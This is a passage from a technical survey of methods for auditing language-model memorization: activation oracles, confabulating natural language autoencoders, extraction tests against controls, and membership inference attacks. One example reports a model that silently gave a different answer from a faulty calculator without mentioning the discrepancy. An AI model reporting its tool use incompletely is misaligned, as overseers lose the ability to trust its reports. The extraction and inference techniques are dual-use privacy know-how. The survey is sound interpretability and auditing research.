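Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 target models, each of which had learned to give hints about one secret word without writing it. An oracle received activations from a prompt such as "Hint me" and had to name the word. Without the activations, its input would be identical for all 20 targets, so guessing would be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles named the right word 22% to 43% of the time in free text, and 53% to 65% of the time when the researchers had them score each of the 20 words instead.

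The targets differed only in which word they had learned, so the oracles must have detected something that training had put in the targets. This is more encouraging than the PersonaQA result, perhaps because, unlike PersonaQA, this task uses ordinary words that the oracle already knows, such as "blue", and a request for a hint prompts the target to activate its word.

Asking an oracle to write down its confidence did not help an auditor tell which answers to trust. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence, on average, to its wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed worked much better. A random correct answer had higher agreement than a random wrong one 72% to 89% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Scoring the listed words raised this to between 92% and 96%.

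A verbalizer's confidence in an answer does not show whether the answer came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own memorization. A verbalizer that had memorized a private letter would probably give the same phone number 20 times out of 20.

Oracles can also fail to report what a target has learned. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from targets with secret words, expecting the oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on targets with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a target with the same secret. When one target held both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" target was much worse at reporting "leaf" than "moon", and the "moon" oracle showed the reverse.

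A probe could still find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from its middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because the word was present throughout training but rarely helped answer a training question. An auditor should therefore not treat an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that the model has forgotten it, especially if the oracle was trained on that model's activations. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words.

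### False claims in NLA descriptions

NLAs do not need a question, so a question cannot suggest the answer. They still confabulate, making claims the source text does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in NLA descriptions against the original text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims usually had some connection to the text.

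Two signals helped separate true claims from false ones. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The second, weaker signal was the reconstructor's accuracy, which fell more on average when the researchers deleted a true claim from a description than when they deleted a false one. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did.

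*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text contains a performer's real name. The NLA correctly described the passage as being about someone's real name but offered several wrong names. Such a description can still help rebuild the activation, and the reward does not depend on whether the name is right. This may explain why training for better reconstruction does not remove confabulation.

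Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Their confabulation index also counts writing defects, so it partly measures prose quality. These correlations are also weak evidence of cause, since any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. Unsupported content alone rose less, by up to 11 percentage points. This still differs from the earlier study, which found a flat rate using other models and another judge.

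For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of these claims may still be true. An NLA's correct description of what the model is about to write may count as unsupported because it isn't in the text yet.

The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions about a text, giving it either the text's own description or that of a closely related one. The two texts might, for example, describe the loan of a book in almost the same words but swap the lender and the borrower. They scored the difference as

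$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{matching description})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{mismatched description})}$$

A score of 0 means the right description was no more useful than the wrong one. The average score rose from about 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4. At the start, the correct answer was typically two or three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one, and this rose to between three and eleven times. An NLA's descriptions can therefore become more informative about a particular text while containing more unsupported claims.

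The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Flow-NLA had a lower share of unsupported or contradicted claims than ordinary NLAs (61% to 73%, compared with 78% to 84%), with similar usefulness.

Lek and colleagues also cite *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, a July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner. It found that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations with similar accuracy, even though their descriptions differed in plausibility. If so, good reconstruction cannot show which of two conflicting descriptions is right.

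### Claims about the text and claims about the model

All these confabulation rates come from comparing descriptions with the input text, whereas a memorization audit is meant to find out what the target stores in its weights. Suppose the target is given only the opening of a private letter, and the verbalizer's description includes a phone number from the letter's last line. Lek and colleagues would count this number as unsupported under their measure. But if the number is correct and the verbalizer never trained on the letter, it is strong evidence that the target memorized it. A perfect summary of the opening would count as fully supported but would be no evidence of memorization.

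A low confabulation rate is therefore weak evidence that a verbalizer can read stored knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their results cover only claims about the input, not claims about what the model is thinking.

The two reliability signals are also weaker evidence when the verbalizer may have memorized the item. The verbalizer could repeat the phone number at every token it associates with the letter. Deleting the number could also hurt reconstruction, because a reconstructor that had memorized the same letter could use the number to infer which letter the target was processing.

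Specific details make the best evidence because they are hard to guess. A random guess has one chance in ten of picking the right food from ten labels, but one in ten billion of matching a ten-digit number. But specific details are also what NLAs most often get wrong, so a wrong number is only weak evidence that the target has not memorized the right one.

### Tracing an answer to its source

When a verbalizer gets a phone number right, the pattern of results across four tests depends on where the number came from. The table shows whether the answer should still be right in each test.

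| Source of the number | Verbalizer gets the text instead of activations | Only the verbalizer trained on the letter | Only the target trained on the letter | Activations from another text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | No | No | Yes | No |
| Verbalizer's weights | Yes | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Input text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The question itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text-only test requires the fewest resources. It should use the verbalizer's own weights where possible, since another model may lack the verbalizer's knowledge, and allow enough tokens for a full answer. As before, the verbalizer should start from a model that never trained on the letter. Otherwise, it may pass this test using a memory copied from the target.

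Training only one of the two models gives the clearest evidence, but a negative result in the target-only test may just mean that the verbalizer is weak. Li and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this difficulty by finding inputs that the two models answer differently on their own. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading the target.

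Mismatched activations reveal answers that do not depend on the target's state, and they can also show that a question is leading. Li and colleagues gave a verbalizer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and a prompt containing the claim that the currency must be the shekel. The verbalizer's output was "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." But this test cannot separate the target's memory from the verbalizer's when both depend on recognizing the letter, because different activations would remove the cue for both.

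An answer that passes these tests still needs confirmation by a method that does not use the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a case where a faulty calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. In another case, they traced unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples.

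The simplest way to confirm that the target model has stored a fact is to prompt it directly. On the fantasy version of PersonaQA, direct prompts recovered most of the countries that neither verbalizer could name.

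## Testing the model by extraction

In an extraction test, the tester prompts the target model directly, without a probe, dictionary or verbalizer that could have stored the text itself. This makes extraction a useful check on the tools in the earlier sections. However, a competent model can produce predictable text that it never saw, and a prompt can contain the text it is meant to elicit.

### Scoring a text

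Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by five choices: the model, the rule for picking each next token, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule for deciding when a score supports a claim of memorization. The usual prompt is the text's own opening. The usual score is the generation probability of the ending $s = (s_1, \dots, s_\ell)$ after the prompt $p$:

$$q(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

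If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole ending has a probability of $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so it would appear about once in 200 attempts. The tester can calculate this without repeated attempts by running the model once over the full text to get each token's probability.

Many studies instead use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. The score is then 1 if the output matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Cooper and colleagues use both greedy decoding and top-40 sampling, where the model picks at random among its 40 most probable tokens. Under top-40 sampling, an ending scores zero if any of its tokens falls outside the 40.

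A high score alone doesn't show that the model memorized the text. By convention, researchers require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). A long match is less likely to be a coincidence, but how much less depends on the text. Fifty tokens of a stock legal notice may be easier to predict than ten tokens of a private letter.

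### Comparing with texts the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues therefore set the threshold with matched non-members, the similar but unseen texts described earlier, which they call controls. The training data must not contain even near copies of these texts. The tester runs the same procedure on the suspected text and on every control.

The comparison is valid if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if the model had not trained on the suspected text, that text's score would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the control scores. A tester can easily break this condition. If a journalist picks out a passage because a chatbot recited it, randomly chosen passages are not a fair comparison. Trying a thousand prompts on the suspected text but only one on each control would also give the suspected text an advantage.

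With $N$ controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the conformal $p$-value is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

This has the same form as the earlier test with random networks, but it compares texts instead of networks. Suppose an auditor is testing a private letter and has 999 similar letters that the developer never obtained. If 4 of them score at least as high as the suspected letter, then

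$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + 4}{999 + 1} = 0.005$$

If the model had not trained on the letter, the letter would have had a 5 in 1,000 chance of ranking among the top five. This chance is the $p$-value, not the probability that the model didn't memorize the letter. An auditor who had decided in advance to accept a false-positive rate of 1% could claim that the model memorized the letter, but one who had chosen 0.1% could not, because the letter would have had to outscore all 999 controls.

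The false-positive rate applies to each text separately. If the auditor tested 200 letters at the 0.005 level and the model had trained on none of them, about one would pass by chance. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5%, the auditor would need 3,999 controls under the simplest correction. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate is below 0.18% for 95% of such sets.

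Poor controls can bias the test in either direction. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected text, the threshold will be too low and the auditor will claim memorization too often. If some of them contain text from the training data, the threshold will be too high and the auditor will miss memorization.

### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

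With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The same test flagged 1.84% of the controls, which is its false-positive floor. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54) could therefore reflect ordinary predictability, although the test can't identify which ones. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the floor was also lower, at 0.04%. That floor came from a single control that contained text from before the cutoff, so even 0.04% is probably too high.

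The generation probabilities show the effect of length more clearly. To hold the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the researchers required a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token ending, but only above 0.0000089 for a 50-token one. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found memorization in 1.06% of passages with the short endings and 2.64% with the long ones. The model reproduced far fewer of the long endings, but they gave more evidence of memorization because the model almost never produced long endings for text it had not seen.

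A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to outscore every control, removing these 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. An auditor who relied on publication dates alone would have missed most of the memorization that the test could detect.

### Measuring how much of a book a model memorized

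A copyright dispute may concern one book rather than a population of passages. For such cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a census, which scores every overlapping 50-token stretch of the book given the 50 tokens before it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and compared each with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff.

The highest-scoring stretch of the later book sets the threshold. Later books often quote older texts. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers therefore removed high-scoring quotations they could trace to an earlier source before setting the threshold. The table shows how much of each training book scored above the threshold, and how much scored at least 100,000 times higher.

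| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Above threshold (%) | 100,000 times above it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3 | 46.4 |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | almost none | almost none |

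A threshold of $10^{-21}$ for 50 tokens corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. Apart from quotations, no passage in Dan Brown's later novel exceeded this threshold, while more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. *Killer Instinct* shows that the method doesn't flag every book in the training data.

The census has no known false-positive rate. Overlapping stretches of one book are not independent samples, and a single later book is a small basis for a threshold. The model may also have learned the names and plot of *The Da Vinci Code* from reviews and summaries, while the later novel's new characters would be unfamiliar to it. That difference could put some stretches above the threshold even if the model had not memorized the book's wording. It is less likely to explain the 55.6% of the book that cleared the threshold by a factor of 100,000 or more.

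Most of this memorized text would be impractical to extract. If a text has probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

At $q = 10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of producing the text takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that both passes the threshold and has a high chance of appearing within a realistic number of attempts. If that means a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% is extractable if up to five token edits are allowed. A court or a privacy regulator may care about either the share that passes the threshold, which describes what the model stores, or the extractable share, which describes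 what its users could obtain.

### Prompts that supply the text

The prompt needs checking too, because it may contain the text being extracted. In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B 50-token Wikipedia passages and asked it to repeat them word for word. It exactly repeated 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the passages it had never seen. Using unseen passages as controls reveals the problem without any special rule against such prompts, because copying raises their scores just as much.

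Summaries can also supply a text, though less obviously. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Xinyue Liu and three co-authors, reports that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The researchers divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize each excerpt at about half its length. They then had models fine-tuned on other books generate 100 expansions of each summary. After removing five-word overlaps with the prompt, they counted any run of five or more words that matched the book as memorized.

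Cooper, writing without coauthors, objects that a model can rebuild short phrases from the details in a summary. In an invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the book happens to contain the same eight words. The procedure counts all eight as memorized because the summary never contains five of them in a row. In 24 of the paper's 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20% to 51%, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

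The researchers did run a control, fine-tuning the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, and GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. But this control changes the fine-tuning data, whereas the objection concerns the tested book. Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the 85–90% reflects memorization. Cooper does accept the longest matches as real extraction, including one of about 460 words, because no summary could explain them.

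### How much a searched prompt can carry

When testers search for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, the prompt itself can store part of the text that seems to come from the model. Similarly, prompts tuned to elicit facts have encoded common answers.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, try to limit this by requiring a short prompt. They search for the shortest prompt that makes the model output the text, then divide the text's length in tokens by the prompt's. If this adversarial compression ratio is above 1, they count the text as memorized.

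Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt for 17 tokens of text, a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, a ratio of 1.05. The model was finished years before Brunson spoke, so it can't have memorized the remark. The prompt for Brunson's remark included several of his words, such as "worst", "think" and "possible scenario".

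Cooper and colleagues' counterexample shows that a looser version of the test can pass an unseen text, but not that the original version would have passed the same text. Schwarzschild and colleagues define success as exact output under greedy decoding. Their released code uses a slightly different check, and in 11 of 16 runs, prompts that passed it did not make the model output the exact text. Cooper and colleagues instead accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities was at least 0.9. For Brunson's 23-token remark, a prompt could pass with only about a 9% chance of producing the whole remark in one attempt.

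A simple bound shows why a ratio above 1 is weak evidence in any case. A prompt of $m$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ carries at most

$$m \log_2 |V| \text{ bits}$$

There are only $|V|^m$ such prompts, and under greedy decoding each one leads to a single output, so the bound holds however long the search runs. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt token can carry up to about 15 bits. Ordinary English is much more predictable than random tokens. The table assumes, for illustration, that a model needs 4 bits per token to encode a text it has not memorized.

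| Text | Text tokens | Prompt tokens | Most the prompt can carry (bits) | Needed for the text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky's line | 17 | 14 | 210 | 68 |
| Brunson's remark | 23 | 22 | 329 | 92 |
| A private letter (invented) | 500 | 10 | 150 | 2,000 |

Either quotation could fit in its prompt several times over. Under this assumption, the prompt would be too small to hold the text only if the ratio exceeded about 3.7. By contrast, at least 1,850 of the letter's 2,000 bits would have to come from the model. Real searches probably can't use a prompt's full capacity, so the bound probably overestimates how much of a text the prompt could supply. A text that exceeds the bound by a wide margin is strong evidence of memorization, but a text within it could have come from either the prompt or the model.

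The text's own opening is a safer prompt because nobody chose its words to encode the ending. A 50-token opening could in principle carry about 750 bits, but it contains only as much information about the ending as an opening normally would.

A single trained vector can hold an entire text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and trained one input vector for each text so that the model would predict the text's tokens from the vector. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The table shows the longest texts that one vector could hold.

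| Text | Llama 3.2 1B (tokens) | Llama 3.1 8B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, probably in the training data | 512 | 1,568 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 512 | 1,568 |
| Random words | 316 | 792 |

The models could not have memorized the new fan fiction, but one vector held as much of it as of the old books. Random words took up more space because the models couldn't predict any of them from grammar or context. The vector for the larger model supplied between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for each of the three kinds of text, more than enough for the 2,000-bit letter in the previous table.

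If an auditor trains a vector on a letter and the model then recites the letter, the recitation is almost no evidence about the model. Kuratov and colleagues separate the vector's contribution from the model's by subtracting the tokens that the model predicts correctly without the vector. On the old books, the vector accounted for an average of 1,094 tokens in the larger model. This subtraction measures what the vector adds, but it can't determine whether the model predicts the remaining tokens from memory or from general skill.

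If the auditor finds a prompt by search or training, they should repeat the whole process on each matched non-member. If it succeeds as often on these unseen texts, success on the suspected text is not evidence of memorization. The auditor can also tune one prompt on other texts and then use it unchanged on the suspected text and the controls. Such a prompt can't contain the suspected text, although it may still exploit patterns the texts share.

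### Text that was missing from the training data

Some researchers doubt that extraction proves memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens for which the model could produce the second half when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them.

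When Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of these sequences, they found near copies of every one. They then applied a much stricter filter that removed any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The share of sequences the retrained model could complete fell to about 1%, and many of those followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment's design on another model, found that many of the sequences that model completed at the start were software licenses and other boilerplate. Such texts usually exist in many slightly different versions.

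Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it, since a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. They trained small models on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share they could complete fell until it almost exactly matched the share for 10,000 unseen sequences. They concluded that generalization explained all the successful extractions from the largest training sets.

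Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near copies of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes one of these near copies may have memorized the training text it resembles. This answers the 40% figure well, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. It doesn't explain the Roman numerals, but those are predictable text, and including similar sequences among the controls would raise the threshold.

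The two sides also disagree less than the reply suggests. Liu and colleagues mainly criticize using shared runs of tokens to decide what was in the training data, and they report that most sequences their model could complete did have a source in that data.

The reply to Morris and colleagues is less conclusive. Near copies in their test set could have raised the rate on unseen text, but showing this would require counting them. The result is also consistent with the conformal test, which would not indicate memorization when training texts and controls score alike. Extraction may still be reliable for other models or texts. OLMo 2 32B completed 0.74% of 50-token endings from its training data, compared with at most 0.04% of unseen ones, and some passages occur many times in the training data of large models.

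Morris and colleagues' estimate of storage capacity helps explain how both findings can be true. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models trained on random data. If that rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They say one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of data, about 2,000 times more. A model like this can't store most of its training data word for word, but it has plenty of room for particular letters or books.

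Relying on near copies risks circular reasoning. If an auditor looks for a near copy only after an unseen text scores well, and uses a loose enough definition, they can reclassify almost any counterexample as training data. The auditor should therefore decide what counts as a near copy before seeing the scores.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately hide a text from such a search. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word after fine-tuning on copies with half their tokens replaced. The models had memorized these texts in every practical sense, although a search for shared runs of tokens would find nothing. A search that finds no match therefore doesn't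 prove that a text was absent from the training data. For the same reason, when a tester fine-tunes the target model to make it reveal more, the fine-tuning data needs the same scrutiny as a prompt.

### When extraction fails

A model may have memorized a text that it doesn't produce in the standard test, because the test may look at the wrong output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B produced a slightly altered version of a passage, so it failed the standard test. But with top-40 sampling, it had a 14% chance of producing the exact words, and at least a 36% chance of producing either those words or one of two close variants.

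Such misses are common. The share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B would produce with a probability of at least 0.001 was 1.42% when the researchers required exact wording and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

Chat training can also hide memorized text without erasing it. Cooper describes an experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned in earlier training.

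Some memorized text may not come out under any practical prompt. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the census threshold but could not be extracted within 100,000 attempts. In some of Morris and colleagues' small models, extraction failed on every training text, but a simple test based on prediction error could still identify which texts the model had trained on, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.97.

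## Testing the model by membership inference

A membership inference test can detect that a model trained on a text even if the model never reproduces it. The tester queries the target model directly, as in extraction, but looks for signs that the model trained on the text. The simplest sign is a low loss, meaning the model predicts the text with little error. But a model also has a low loss on predictable text it did not train on, so the tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

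### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this by training other models. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) was designed for classifiers and has five steps:

1. Train many models like the target, usually 256, on random samples of similar data. Half of them should train on the item in question.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each model gives to the item's correct label, and convert it to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The log-odds roughly follow a normal distribution, while the probabilities crowd near 0 and 1.
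3. Calculate the mean and variance of the log-odds for the models that trained on the item ($\mu_{\text{in}}$, $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$) and for those that did not ($\mu_{\text{out}}$, $\sigma_{\text{out}}^2$).
4. Calculate the target model's own log-odds on the item, $s$.
5. Divide the likelihood of $s$ under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. Infer membership if this ratio, $\Lambda$, exceeds a chosen threshold.

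With two normal distributions, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln \Lambda = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2} + \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2}$$

Suppose models average 4 on an unusual item if they trained on it and 1 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. If the target scores 3.5, then $\ln\Lambda = 0 + 3.125 - 0.125 = 3$, so the score is about 20 times as likely if the target trained on the item. For an easy item, the two averages might be 3.6 and 3.5. A score of 3.5 then gives a ratio of about 1, so it is not evidence for or against training on the item.

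Counterfactual memorization is the difference between the average scores of models trained with an item and models trained without it, whereas LiRA tests which group one particular model resembles more. A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only models trained without the item and tests whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. Carlini and colleagues found this version only slightly weaker.

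*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain what a plain loss score misses. The first term is large when training on an item makes models much more consistent on it. The target's loss on that one item cannot show this, but the spread of its losses over many items can. The effect was strong in image classifiers but weak in five small language models, where LiRA could use little more than a shift in the average.

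Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers score these attacks. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), because two attacks with the same accuracy can expose people to different degrees. For example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first can expose anyone.

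On a classifier of small photographs, predicting membership by thresholding the loss was about 60% accurate. But only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, so the attack did worse than random guessing on the images it ranked as likeliest members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members, while LiRA identified 8.4% of them. On a small language model trained for 20 passes over its text, LiRA identified 1.4% of members.

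### Cheaper scores

Almost nobody can train 256 copies of a large language model. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes several scores that don't require this, including the first five in the table. All except the plain loss are designed to correct for the difficulty of the text, but none does so completely.

| Score | What it measures | What it fails to cancel out |
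|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's average error on the text | How predictable the text is |
| Min-K% | The average log-probability of the least probable k% of tokens | How rare the text's hardest words are |
| Zlib ratio | The model's error relative to the text's size after file compression | Predictability from grammar or facts, which a file compressor misses |
| Neighbor comparison | The error relative to versions with one word replaced | The replacement words may simply be less natural |
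| Smaller-model ratio | The error relative to a smaller model trained on the same data | The larger model's general advantage, which varies by text |
| Base-model ratio | A fine-tuned model's error relative to the model before fine-tuning | Improvement on all text of the same kind |

A smaller model trained on the same data may also have memorized the text, in which case the ratio cancels part of the memorization signal. The base model avoids this problem if the text appeared only in fine-tuning.

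Membership is much easier to detect for fine-tuning data, which models often see several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. It compares how much fine-tuning raised the correct token's log-probability at some of these positions with how much it lowered it at others. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the method identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

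The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, the membership inference method identified 82.6% of members when fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when fine-tuning updated a small set of added weights. We could therefore infer little about the first model from a test that fails on the second, even though both were trained on the same articles.

### High scores without a model

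Many early tests on pretrained language models greatly overstated how well these scores work. Researchers rarely had a random sample of text that the developer had held out of training, so they often used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two groups without querying any model. They did this on all eight test sets they examined, five of which appear below. AUC is the ranking measure used earlier for probes (AUROC), given here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50%.

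| Test set | Measure | Best attack on a model (%) | Blind method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| Preprints, all earlier ones and one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Preprints, two neighboring months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5 | 2.7 |

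WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. Checking whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 onward identified 52.3% of members. The 94.7% came from a classifier that used only which words a passage contained. Such a classifier could memorize the passages, so Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

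Narrowing the gap in time between the groups helps, but even one month can leave a difference. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a vision conference. Groups that match on average can also still contain a few items that reveal which group they came from. Das and colleagues found Russian letters that were much more common in one group of image captions than the other, even though the dataset's creators had matched the groups carefully.

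If a blind method succeeds, the attack's score would be unsurprising even if the model had memorized nothing, so the score cannot be used as evidence of memorization. The attack may still have relied on different clues, and the model may still have memorized some of its training data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used a fairer comparison, between the training and test portions of the Pile, a public text collection. According to Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, the scores that take little compute did barely better than guessing on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The 2024 study attributed this to the models being trained on most texts about once, and to near copies making members hard to distinguish from non-members.

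### Strong attacks on matched data

The scores that take little compute might have failed because they were weak, or because there was little to find. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale to separate these explanations. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so that members and non-members did not differ systematically. Each attack used 128 comparison models and the loss on the whole text.

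LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 70% when the models made one pass over the training data, as is typical. The highest AUC was 69.9%, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was only 55.3%. Repeating the data made detection easier. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 57.3% to 79.7%.

Decisions about individual texts were also unstable, which the averages don't show. The chance that LiRA correctly identified a given member had an average standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across training runs. For many texts this chance was near 50%, so a different random order of training data could reverse the answer. Texts seen later in training were easier to identify, probably because the model had partly forgotten the earlier ones.

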